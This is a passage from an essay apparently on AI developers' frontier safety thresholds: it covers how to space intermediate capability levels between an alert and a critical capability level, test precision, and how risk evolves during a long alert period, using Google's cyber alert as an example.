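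distance between levels = between *r* × *T* and 2 × *r* × *T*

Here *r* is the developer's best estimate of the rate of progress. That is good enough for spacing the levels, because a mistake in the spacing only makes them less informative. The buffer as a whole must still allow for the fastest plausible rate, because a buffer that is too small leaves people unprotected.

In the example, with expected progress of 1.25 points a month and tests every three months, levels should be between 3.75 and 7.5 points apart. The developer could add levels at 65, 70 and 75, between the alert at 60 and the CCL at 80, and would expect models to reach a new level every four months. If models passed two levels between tests, the developer would know that progress was faster than expected. If they stayed at one level for a year, it would have reason to check whether progress had slowed or the test had stopped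 working.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests simpler margins, such as setting a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert, or acting at "substantial" harm rather than waiting for "severe" harm. A halfway threshold is easy to explain and much better than no margin. But models might cover the second half in three years or three months, so a developer needs to know the rate of progress to judge whether halfway is early enough.

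The test also has to be precise enough to distinguish the levels. On a test with 12 challenges, each solved challenge adds about 8 points out of 100, so the test cannot separate levels 5 points apart. If the same model's score varies by 5 points between runs, a new alert could be due to chance. The developer would then need more challenges, more attempts at each, or fewer levels.

Google's cyber alert lasted 17 months, about seven times the company's average interval between model cards. In hindsight, the rule would have called for three to six levels between the alert and the CCL. Even one level in the middle would have split the alert into two periods of eight or nine months, each still long by this rule.

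Nobody had that hindsight in May 2025, so a developer has to estimate the rate and correct it after each test. It could use a method that Anterola and colleagues propose for automated AI research, which is to measure AI progress, establish its usual trend, and then check whether a new model breaks that trend. They use this to define a dangerous acceleration, but a break in the trend would also mean that the developer's buffer rests on an outdated rate. The developer should then recalculate the buffer before it places any more levels.

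### When waiting makes people safer

After a large earthquake, the risk of another falls over time, as Omori's law describes, so a quiet week leaves people safer even if nobody has done anything. But when a capability keeps rising, each month of waiting uses up part of the margin. After 13 months at 1.25 points a month, the best model in the example scores 76.25. At the fastest plausible rate, it would gain the remaining 3.75 points in six weeks.

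A quiet year rules out the possibility that the CCL was only a few months away, so people should become more confident that the buffer is wide. But the risk over the next few months can still rise. Suppose a developer thinks at the start that models are equally likely to reach the CCL after 6, 12, 18 or 24 months. The chance that they reach it within the first six months is one in four. If they haven't reached it by then, the chance for the next six months is one in three, and if they still haven't after a full year, it is one in two.

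What a long alert shows depends on what the developer thought possible at the start. If it believed that models would reach the CCL either within six months or not for ten years, six months without reaching it would be very good news. To choose between these views, the developer needs evidence about how capable the models are now. If scores keep rising on a test that still has room for higher scores, the ten-year view becomes harder to believe, however long the alert has been on.
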